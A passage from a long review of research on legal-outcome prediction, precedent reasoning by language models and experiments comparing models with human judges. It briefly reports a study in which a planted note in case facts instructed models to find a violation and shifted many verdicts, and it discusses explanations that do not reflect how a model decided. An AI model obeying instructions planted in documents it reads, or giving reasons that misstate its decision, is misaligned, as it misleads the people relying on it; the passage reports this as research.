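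On the first task, the original model's overlap with the expert was within the margin of error of random choice. The full treatment raised the overlap by 3.5 to 6 points across the four tasks, but it stayed below 50% on all of them. The effect on prediction was even smaller, with F1 on the first task rising from 81.2 to 81.5. It was almost impossible to tell from a model's accuracy whether it was using the passages that an expert considered relevant.

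These comparisons rest on samples of 50 cases or fewer, and a single expert sorted the words. She marked "religious" as a distraction because the word alone doesn't show which right is at issue, and another lawyer might disagree. The method also removes only distractions that somebody has noticed, and no list of words would remove a difference in emphasis. The expert observed that the Court sometimes stresses the failures of national authorities when it finds a violation, and their efforts when it does not.

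### Claims that fail

An applicant to the Court invokes particular articles of the Convention, and the Court accepts some claims and rejects others. Researchers usually train a predictor to list the articles that the state violated, which puts an article that the applicant invoked without success in the same category as one that the applicant never mentioned.

A model can do well on this task by identifying the subject of the complaint. In the data that Santosh and colleagues used, the Court found a violation in 85% of the cases where applicants claimed an unfair trial. A model that lists the fair-trial article whenever a complaint is about a trial will usually be right, even if it has learned nothing about what makes a trial unfair.

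Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, tested positive and negative outcomes separately. They call a successful claim positive because it extends the law to new facts, and a rejected claim negative because it narrows the law. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) states that negative precedent binds a court much as positive precedent does.

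The best simple classifier had an F1 of 75.06 on successful claims. On rejected claims, the best score was 10.09, below the 11.12 from random guessing.

A shortage of examples does not explain this result. For two articles, the training data contained more rejected claims than successful ones, but the models still did worse on the rejected ones. On one of these articles, two of the four types of model failed to identify any rejected claims. Some models read only the start of each case, but this was not the main problem, since a model that could read eight times as much text did no better with the same simple method.

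Valvoda and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in distinguishing, which means explaining how the facts of a new case differ from those of a precedent. An applicant's lawyer builds each claim on precedents that favour it, so the Court often has to distinguish those precedents to reject the claim. Successful claims resemble earlier successful claims, but rejected claims may have little in common with one another.

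They give an example involving three cases about family life:

- In *Wetjen*, religious parents caned their children, and the German state placed the children in foster care. The Court found no violation.
- In *Shuruk*, a mother objected to sending her child to the father, who had joined an ultra-orthodox Jewish movement and whom she accused of violence. The Court found a violation.
- In *Suss*, Germany denied a divorced father access to his daughter because the parents kept quarrelling during visits. The Court found no violation.

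A lawyer would connect *Wetjen* to *Suss*, because in both cases the state was protecting a child from the parents' behaviour. But *Wetjen* looks more like *Shuruk*, since both involve religion, abuse and state intervention. The best simple classifiers had trained on *Shuruk* and *Suss* but got *Wetjen* wrong.

The researchers then built a model that first predicts which articles the applicant will invoke, then predicts which claims will succeed, and treats the others as rejected. It correctly predicted the outcome of *Wetjen* and raised the F1 score on rejected claims to 24.01. Valvoda and colleagues say the model did not do this by learning anything about the law. Claims and successful outcomes are both fairly easy to predict, and the model subtracts the predicted successes from the predicted claims.

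An AI that learned values in the same way would recognise that a request concerns privacy and give the usual verdict. It would do badly when a new fact makes the request an exception, such as the husband being unconscious and possibly having taken pills.

### Disputes missing from the record

Most disputes never reach a judge, and those that do are not a random sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a plaintiff demands £100,000 and a trial would cost each side £15,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain £75,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose £105,000. Any settlement between those two sums would leave both better off.

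More generally, let *p* be the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *d* the defendant's estimate of it, *J* the sum at stake and *C* the total cost of a trial. In this simple version, the parties go to trial only if (*p* − *d*) × *J* is greater than *C*. In the example, the plaintiff's estimate would have to be more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. Such a large difference is more likely when the law or the evidence is unclear, so clear cases tend to settle and judgments mostly concern close ones. Priest and Klein argued that, if both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will tend to win about half of the cases that reach trial, whether the law is generous or strict towards them.

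This selection has an advantage for training a model, because close cases may resemble the near-miss cases, from which the welfare networks learned much more than from ordinary ones. But the clear examples that casuists start from are scarce in the record. A training set might contain thousands of judgments about car accidents but very few in which a drunk driver hit someone on the pavement, because insurers settle such claims. Plaintiffs' win rate is also a poor guide to how the law treats a typical dispute.

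The European Court of Human Rights screens out most applications before judgment. Aletras and colleagues report that in 2015 the Court gave 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, most of them through a single judge. The Court does not publish most of these rejections. The judgments represent about 1% of the applications it disposed of that year, so a model trained only on them would probably overestimate a typical new application's chance of success.

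### One judge or many

A collection of judgments also combines the decisions of judges who may disagree. Zambrano describes a 2020 experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling in which a model predicted the outcomes of human rights cases with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone.

Zambrano's study tested whether a model predicts rulings better if it learns from one judge's decisions instead of many judges'. It used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. The French Civil Code lists considerations for these decisions but does not rank them, so judges have wide discretion. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with code words because French law makes it a crime to analyse or predict the decisions of named judges.

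The language model Llama 3.3 extracted features from each judgment, including what each parent asked for, the child's wishes, any history of abuse, and the parents' work and housing. Standard machine learning methods then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained 13 specialist models, each on the rulings of one judge, and one general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

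With random forests, each of the 13 single-judge models did better on its own judge's cases than the general model did, by an average of five F1 points. With each of two other methods, nine of the 13 did better. Zambrano concludes that judges have stable individual patterns that do not transfer to other judges.

The results fit that conclusion, but other explanations are possible. Each specialist was tested on only 62 to 165 rulings. Many families had separate rulings for several children, and the paper does not mention keeping siblings together when the rulings were split into training and test sets. A specialist could therefore have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, an advantage the general model would not have had on that judge's cases. Most of the judges also sat in a single city, so a specialist may have learned a court's habits as well as a judge's.

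Some patterns transferred between judges. A random forest trained on the decisions of a judge in Besançon scored 92 on the cases of a judge in Saint-Denis, on an island in the Indian Ocean, higher than the 85 scored by the model trained on the Saint-Denis judge's own decisions.

Zambrano intended the features to include only what someone could know before the ruling, but the language model extracted them from the finished judgment. One feature, whether each parent was fit to care for the child, may be the judge's own conclusion. The study therefore still has the problem that its facts were written after the decision.

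Zambrano also removed groups of features to see which mattered. Without the parents' requests and the child's wishes, the general model's F1 fell from 79 to 61. The requests also have legal force, because French judges may rule only on what the parties ask for. Removing the features about abuse, neglect and other behaviour did not lower the score at all. Abuse may still affect French judges' decisions. Only 6.9% of the rulings reported abuse by the father, and a fact that decides a small number of cases can have almost no effect on an overall score.

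Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta's 2025 study of asylum decisions gives stronger reason for concern. According to Zambrano, their models relied more on who the judge was and when the hearing took place than on the grounds for persecution or the applicant's credibility. When the researchers kept only the decisions of six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did, the F1 score rose from 89.8 to 93.8. The models did better because these judges were more predictable, although the legal questions were no easier.

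### Prediction without reasons

Many uses of prediction do not require reasons. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as a set of predictions about what courts will do. A client deciding whether to settle mainly wants to know the chance of winning. Aletras and colleagues suggested that the European Court of Human Rights could use predictions to prioritize applications that probably involve a violation. According to Council of Europe slides about their research, such models learn only correlations and existing biases, but a reliable correlation is enough for deciding whether to settle or which applications to prioritize.

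This defence works because the court, not the predictor, makes the decision. If a predictor relies on a court's drafting habits and the court changes them, its errors will show up within the next few judgments. An AI that has learned its values from verdicts makes its own decisions. When it wrongly refuses a request, usually no court rules on the matter afterwards, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

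The two uses also call for different information. An asylum seeker's lawyer should want a predictor to use the judge's record. But an AI that learned how to treat asylum seekers from the same verdicts would copy that judge's severity along with the law. And if one word can change the AI's verdict, a user can add that word to get the answer they want.

Valvoda and colleagues object to treating a violation of the law like a tumour, which is present or absent whatever the doctor thinks. A judge's ruling helps determine what the law is, and some judges depart from precedent because they believe it leads to the wrong result. Such a ruling would count as a forecasting error for a predictor trained on earlier cases, even if the judge was right to change course.

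## Explaining, citing and distinguishing precedents

A judge must explain which precedents support a ruling and why those that favour the other side do not apply. A model can predict the winner without being able to do either. Researchers have built separate tests for parts of this work, from recognising a holding to drafting a whole judgment. Stronger models have since replaced most of those tested, so the scores are a better guide to which parts are hard than to what the best models can do today.

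### Identifying the holding

When American judges cite a case, they often add a short summary of its holding in brackets. CaseHOLD, a data set from 2021, hides the summary and offers five candidates. The four wrong ones are real holdings from other cases with similar wording. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, reported an F1 score of 74.4 for GPT-4o. By October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, could answer 88.2% of the 5,314 test questions correctly, as Demir (2026) found in *Commit or Abstain?*

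The models may have read many of these judgments in training. When Demir gave them only the citation, the strongest model picked the right holding about three times in four. But anonymising the case names and citations in the full passages lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 points, so the models did not need to recognise the case.

In another version of the test, Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these" to every question. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly picked a holding in 38% of the 1,670, and the other five text-generating models did so in 62% to 86%. One passage said that a court should not introduce a remedy just because it looks better in hindsight. All six models chose a holding about remedies sought too late, which is on the same topic but makes a different point.

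Much of the success on the original questions may therefore come from choosing the closest match, which works only if the right answer is on the list. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, wrongly picked a holding in only 30% of the altered questions, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that had one. Demir used low reasoning settings and did not test the largest companies' strongest models, which might do better.

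CaseHOLD also omits the hardest part of finding a holding, which is deciding how general the rule should be. A judge has already made that decision in writing the summary, so the model never has to choose, for example, between a rule about beverages and a rule about anything that can injure people.

### Finding the relevant factors

HYPO and CATO needed people to enter the important facts of each case. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested whether small language models pick up CATO's 26 factors when they read a description. Language models wrote and labelled about 7,000 short passages that each expressed a factor, and another 900 that expressed none. Zhang and Ashley then checked whether a simple classifier could detect each factor from the small models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

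The researchers measured how often the classifier ranked a passage with the factor above one without it. Guessing would give 50%, and the classifier reached at least 99.8% for every factor in all three models. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs did almost as well, so the result does not show that the models represent the legal idea separately from its usual vocabulary.

Zhang and Ashley also looked for the single internal feature that best indicated each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature appears to score highest for two factors: that someone could learn the secret by taking the product apart, and that the defendant had actually done so. The difference matters when a defendant could have taken the product apart but bribed an employee instead. Confusing the two completely would lower a feature's score by only about two points, because only about 4% of the passages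 that lack one factor are about the other.

### Deciding whether a precedent applies

A lawyer who cites a case for a proposition needs the case to support it, not just to address the same subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The model received the citing paragraph and the text of the cited page or case, and had to say whether the citation supported the claim.

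The 14 configurations tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the range of their results on court opinions.

| Alteration | Share of altered citations that models caught |
|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% |

When models accepted a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the right topic. Some of these decisions may have been correct, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. In a small check, three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels for court opinions 88% of the time on average.

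The models that caught more wrong pages also tended to reject more valid citations. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but rejected 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and rejected 4%. Telling models to check the cited page itself raised detection by 10 to 28 points, but it also led them to reject more valid citations.

A model that relies on precedents also has to identify how later courts have treated them. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case, and asked them to classify the treatment, with labels such as limited, criticised or invalidated. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, classifying 79% of 239 citations correctly. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that was the correct label for most citations.

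Full opinions are harder for models. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Given the full text of the later decision, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled case 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on the 17 from before 1882. When the question named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered "no" for 55 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131.

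### Distinguishing a precedent

Any two cases differ in many ways, and a judge has to work out which differences justify a different result. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) turned CATO's method for doing this into a test. They gave each model a list of factors for a new case and for a precedent, so the model did not have to find them in a text. In the harder tasks, the model also received a diagram linking the factors to broader legal issues.

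A difference is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down by pointing to another fact that serves the same purpose.

One of the test problems shows how this works. In the precedent, the defendant won despite using invasive techniques to get the plaintiff's information. The information concerned customers and suppliers, and the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum. In the new case, the plaintiff disclosed information to the defendant during negotiations. The plaintiff is the only manufacturer of the product, and the defendant's product is identical. The new plaintiff wants to distinguish the precedent and can point to four differences:

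- the new case lacks the public disclosure
- the information does not concern customers and suppliers
- the new plaintiff is the only manufacturer
- the defendant's product is identical.

A reasoning version of Qwen3, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering, handled the public disclosure correctly. The plaintiff can emphasise that nothing similar happened in the new case. But the difference is not significant, because the defendant can reply that this plaintiff also gave information away, in negotiations, so the plaintiff's efforts to keep it secret are in doubt in both cases.

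OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b listed all four differences correctly but misjudged one of them, the identical product, because it missed a link in the diagram. It concluded that this difference was significant because nothing in the precedent had helped the earlier plaintiff on the same issues. But the invasive techniques had helped that plaintiff show improper conduct, one of the issues the identical product bears on, and the plaintiff had still lost. The defendant can therefore play the difference down.

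The table shows accuracy on 253 problems for each task.

| Model | List the differences | Assess one difference | Find all significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

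In the last task, one wrong item makes the whole answer wrong, but this strict marking does not fully explain the low scores. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight differences. If GPT-5 had assessed each difference with 92% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would have got all eight right about half the time. It scored 23%, so either it lost accuracy when it had to combine the steps or these problems were harder.

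Zhang and colleagues emphasise that models produced more reasoning when they answered wrongly. On the middle task, GPT-5 generated 45% more reasoning text for wrong answers than for right ones. But the same pattern would appear if harder problems led to both longer reasoning and more errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less when it was wrong.

All six models date from 2025. Models have since improved greatly at long chains of reasoning, so the last column probably understates what current ones can do. The gap between the first and last columns still matters when testing an AI's use of precedents. An assistant that can list how a new request differs from the phone case may be unable to tell which differences justify departing from it (the husband is unconscious) and which don't (the device is a laptop).

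### Writing the reasons

Drafting a judgment combines all these tasks. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,351 Chinese cases in which a court had ruled on an appeal. Given the first court's judgment and any new facts, a model had to write the appeal judgment, deciding whether to uphold or reverse the first decision.

The best system split the work among four copies of a Qwen3 model, which identified the disputed issues, looked up the law, predicted the result and wrote the judgment. It predicted the result correctly 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the same model alone. Two models built for Chinese law scored 35% and 37%.

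In the full collection, courts upheld the first decision in 89% of cases, so a program that always predicted that result would be right far more often than any of the models, unless the test cases contained many more reversals. The models' drafts nevertheless resembled real judgments, so a draft can evidently read like the court's judgment and still reach the opposite result. The best system scored 0.88 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and gives identical ones a score of 1.

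The test was partly unfair to the models because the input left out the appellant's arguments, which a real appeal court would have. But the summary of new facts came from the appeal judgment itself, so it may have revealed part of the answer, as in many of the prediction studies.

A model that reaches the same result as the court may also have argued differently. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure a court's style of argument. Formalism means deciding by the stated legal rule and setting aside sympathy, fairness and consequences. In the paper's example, an appeal is due within 15 days but arrives on day 16 because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalist judge dismisses it because the statute contains no exception. Another judge might accept it because of the rule's purpose and because dismissing it would be unfair.

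Legal experts labelled 9,183 paragraphs from 272 decisions of two Czech supreme courts with eight types of argument. Arguments from a law's wording, its place in the legal system, case law and scholarly commentary counted as formalistic, while those from history, principles, purpose and practical consequences did not. The best models scored an F1 of 77.5 at identifying the type of argument and 83.8 at classifying whole decisions as formalistic or not. The researchers' analysis of the decisions challenged the common view that courts in the region are formalistic.

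*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) found similar accuracy with decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Four language models had mean F1 scores between 70 and 79. They usually identified arguments from wording most accurately and arguments from the legal system least accurately.

Researchers could use such classifiers to compare a model's judgments with a court's. If the court accepts the late appeal because of the rule's purpose and the model accepts it because of a technical exception, they agree now but may disagree about the next late appeal. Counting arguments doesn't measure their importance, though, because a single principle may outweigh a dozen references to the text.

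### Answers that change with the question

A model that applies the meaning of a legal text should give the same answer however someone phrases the question. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages a satellite navigation device inside the car. The researchers asked each of 15 models nine versions of the question, including whether the policy covered the loss, whether it did not, and whether the model agreed that the policy covered it.

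The 15 models and 138 disputes gave 2,070 sets of nine answers. Only nine of these sets were unanimous on whether the policy covered the loss.

Some models' verdicts changed between versions because the models kept repeating the same answer. "Yes" means "covered" in some versions and "not covered" in others, so a model that always answered "yes", and always picked the first option in a multiple-choice version, would split five to four on every dispute. The smallest instruction-trained model, with one billion parameters, split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

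GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 disputes, but in all nine for only five. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the study included no reasoning models, so current models may be even more consistent.

These results bear on a debate about whether judges should use language models to interpret legal texts. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, describe four proponents:

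- Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two legal scholars, argue that models are already good enough for many contract disputes in which courts use more expensive methods.
- Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, asked models what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" ordinarily mean. He argued that they learn from an enormous range of everyday language, and later described them as a possible aid alongside dictionaries.
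- Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude whole case files and found the opinions it wrote persuasive.

Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that these proposals face two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can reverse the answer. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly consistent answer might measure something other than what the words mean to the people who use them. They also think that persuasive writing is poor evidence of good reasoning, because a language model can produce it without doing the legal work it normally requires.

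The proponents' best answer is that human interpretation is also inconsistent, and costs more. Purushothama and colleagues cannot settle whether people are as inconsistent as models, because they did not put all nine versions of the question to people. They did have answers from 1,338 people, and the models' answers correlated only weakly or moderately with these. Grimmelman and colleagues do not rule out a future role for models. They note that courts have come to accept consumer surveys as evidence in trademark cases, and ask for similar work on the reliability and validity of language models.

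### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

A language model learns from judgments in which reasons and results appear together, so it can write suitable reasons for almost any result. If it would have reached the same verdict without those reasons, the explanation may be legally correct but still misdescribe how the model decided.

Training with reasons can encourage this. *JPO* describes a system for predicting Chinese criminal judgments in which a teacher model wrote explanations for a student model to learn from.

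The teacher could see the correct verdict, and in early experiments it worked backwards from that to the reasons. *JPO* (2026) reports that making the teacher reason forward from the facts improved the student's sentencing predictions. It also made the student's verdicts more responsive to changes in the facts. This was measured with a near-miss test, in which legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury.

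Another test keeps the facts and changes the law. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) give the example of prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model should probably find a violation if asked about the right to private life, but not if asked about torture. The researchers ran this test on real human rights cases, and made similar swaps with the subjects of US Supreme Court cases and the obligations in contracts.

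The seven models named the correct article, subject or obligation in at least two-thirds of their answers, and often in all of them. Swapping that article, subject or obligation for another changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of the court cases and 43% to 50% of the contract cases. An unchanged verdict is sometimes right, because a state may have violated neither article. The fairest figure is for the 12 contract cases in which the answer should have changed, and it did in 50% to 67% of them. Some of the changes may also be noise, since rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the human rights cases.

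Two of the other results look worse for the models than they are. Replacing a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" in CaseHOLD questions changed at most 22% of answers, but the models may have been able to identify the holding from the rest of the passage, as Demir's anonymised questions suggest. Sadhu and colleagues also added a fake note to the facts, instructing the model to find a violation. Models found one in 73% to 96% of cases, but they would often have done so without the note. The note changed their original verdict in 19% to 41% of cases, which is still a serious weakness in a system that reads documents from the parties to a dispute.

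Most of these tests used only 30 cases per model, and the models had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Swapping the law also doesn't test the written explanation directly. To do that, a researcher has to edit the explanation and check whether the verdict changes to match. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Somov and others edited intermediate steps in this way across 12 models and found that the answers often stayed the same.

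Human judges may also settle on a result before they write their reasons, but a court's published reasons constrain later courts either way. A model's explanation does not constrain its next verdict unless someone adds it to the prompt or trains the model on it. If an assistant tells the wife that it declined because her husband had not consented, she will expect it to help once he has. But if consent played no part in the verdict, the assistant may decline again and give a different reason.

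## Language models and human judges deciding the same case

The reasons that judges and models give for a verdict may not be what produced it. Researchers can test whether a fact affects verdicts by giving the same dispute to many judges, changing that fact for some of them, and comparing the results. If the two groups decide differently, the fact probably mattered, even if no one mentioned it.

### A war crimes appeal

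Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly edited for the experiment. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, a legally irrelevant difference. Separately, some received a precedent supporting the lower court's decision, and others received one opposing it.

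This two-by-two design produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one. To measure the effect of sympathy, the researchers compared how often judges upheld the lower court's decision for each defendant, regardless of precedent. To measure the effect of precedent, they compared how often judges upheld the decision under each precedent, regardless of defendant.

The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

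The 45-point figure is imprecise because there were only about 16 judges for each defendant. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 15 to 75 points. There is better evidence for the weak effect of precedent. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent again had a barely detectable effect, with an estimated size smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

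*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 91 students at elite American law schools with 31 of the federal judges. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions depended on the precedent and not on sympathy. The students also consulted the documents differently and wrote different kinds of reasons.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided much as the students had. The table shows how much each fact changed the rate of upholding the decision.

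| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Not detectable | 45 points |
| Law students | About 70 points | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | More than 80 points | Little or none |

The two numbers for precedent are estimates from press figures. Tech.co's *Study* reports that the students followed the precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o more than 90%. If each precedent applied to half the decisions, following it 85% of the time could mean upholding the decision in 85% of one half and 15% of the other, a gap of 70 points.

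Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, without success. However, running one model many times is more like asking one judge to decide the same case repeatedly than like asking many judges. The result is limited to GPT-4o and this appeal, and other wordings might have changed it, given the instability that Purushothama and colleagues found.

### A car accident and two possible laws

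When an accident has links to more than one American state, a court must first decide which state's law applies. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, one of which capped damages.

Klerman and Spamann made eight versions of the case by varying three things. The first was whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming follows an older rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota uses a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The other two were the links to Kansas and Nebraska, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

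In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5. It chose the legally correct state's law in 100% of its decisions, while the judges had done so in 52% of theirs. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did. Posner and Saran see a trend towards error-free formalism in newer models.

The judges were probably not guessing, although tossing a coin to choose between the two laws would give a score of about 50%. In an early version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. A judge who always did this would also follow the law in about half the cases. Klerman and Spamann's own summary, which Lutzi (2023) published as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, adds another explanation, which is that judges who should have used the South Dakota standard tended to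 apply the older rule instead.

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. The judges also worked without the clerks who normally research such questions. The 48-point gap therefore combines mistakes, habits and possibly deliberate choices.

The judges in this experiment showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic party. So the war crimes result does not show that judges generally favour sympathetic parties, and a model unaffected by sympathy would not always decide differently from judges.

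### Conflicts between law and justice

Neither experiment gave the judge a good reason to depart from the law. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) wrote short cases in which the legal rule and a just result conflict, as when an appeal arrives a day late because the lawyer was in hospital. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

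People balanced law and justice, but the models mostly followed whichever one the prompt named. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their verdicts and their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

These models could evidently recognise the unjust result, since they acted on it when asked, but they did not let law and justice limit each other. A person may still look for an exception when deciding the late appeal according to law, or worry about everyone else who met the deadline when deciding it according to justice.

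Katz and Zamir also tried four ways to change the models' decisions. Requiring reasons and providing precedents had little effect on the models, although both affected people. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained much more rigid than people. The effect of asking for a prediction suggests that the models have learned something about how judges depart from rules but don't use it when they act as the judge.

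The small effect of precedents may be compatible with *Judge AI*, even though precedent largely determined GPT-4o's verdict there. In the war crimes appeal, the precedent addressed the one legal point in dispute. But if the prompt already contains a clear rule and the model follows it almost every time, precedents that support the rule can hardly make the model follow it more often.

The research page *AI and the Law* describes Katz's related experiments on contracts in which one party suffers real hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the other party's losses. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it defended strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. The moral defense makes this result harder to explain as obedience to an instruction about law.

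The models varied much less than people from one decision to the next. This usually helps the parties, who might otherwise win or lose depending on which judge they get. But if a single model decides every case, it will repeat any mistake in all of them. When judges disagree, at least some will usually avoid the mistake, and their disagreement can alert a higher court to the problem.

### Breaking a contract

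Models differ widely when the law permits either choice. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on efficient breach, the idea that someone should break a contract when a better offer would leave them richer even after fully compensating the other side. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a contract imposes no duty beyond paying damages if one breaks it. Other legal theorists, such as Seana Shiffrin, think that deliberately breaking a promise wrongs the other party even if the damages cover the loss.

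Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, and his co-author Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic does not explain the difference.

The researchers then made two changes:

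- They added a clause that fixed in advance the sum payable for breach. This raised the rate of recommending breach by an average of 8.9 points. People in earlier experiments had also been more willing to break contracts that contained such clauses.
- They told the model to act as the client's attorney. This raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points. GPT-5 stayed at 100%.

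A formalist has no obvious answer here, because contract law sets what a person must pay for breaking a contract but usually lets them decide whether to break it. The models had to weigh a promise against a profit, and they disagreed far more than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did on the car accident. A developer who tested only questions with a clear legal answer would miss this disagreement.

### Bias and ordinary judgment

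A model that ignores a sympathetic defendant can still be swayed by other irrelevant facts. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5, on short cases adapted from earlier research on people. In one case, employees sued a company for discrimination, and the models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much when the company was prestigious. The human benchmark was about 3 times as much.

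In another case, which involved embezzling from patients, people had given a high-status offender about eight months longer in prison than a low-status one. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year longer than a receptionist, while three other models' sentences for the two differed by about three months or less, in either direction. Whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State also affected the models less than it affected people. But most models rated a student as a better person if a classmate had broken her iPad than if nothing had happened to her, and the effect was larger than in people.

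Liu ran each version only ten times, and the human figures came from separate studies with different wording, so small differences between models and people mean little. Some of the prestige effect could be reasonable, since prestigious employers may pay higher salaries and therefore owe more in lost wages. The variation between runs is a more serious problem, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranging from $20 million to $325 million. Katz and Zamir's finding that models are consistent may not hold when a model has to choose an amount.

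Models can also pick up social expectations that no legal rule states. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel compared people with models in three studies covering more than 10,000 simulated judgments. One study concerned negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Economic theories of law define reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Both people and some of the models gave more weight to whether the precaution was common practice.

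The same models reproduced a less obvious pattern in judgments about consent. People tend to think a lie about what someone is agreeing to undermines consent more than a lie about another fact that mattered to their decision. Models usually detected the facts that influenced people but often weighted them differently. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a later study by Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel, also compares chatbots with people on reasonableness. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others.

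A language model's formalism can therefore depend on the kind of law it applies. Models tend to apply a clear rule strictly, but when the law requires a judgment about what is reasonable, some use social norms much as people do.

### Formalism as a virtue or a failure

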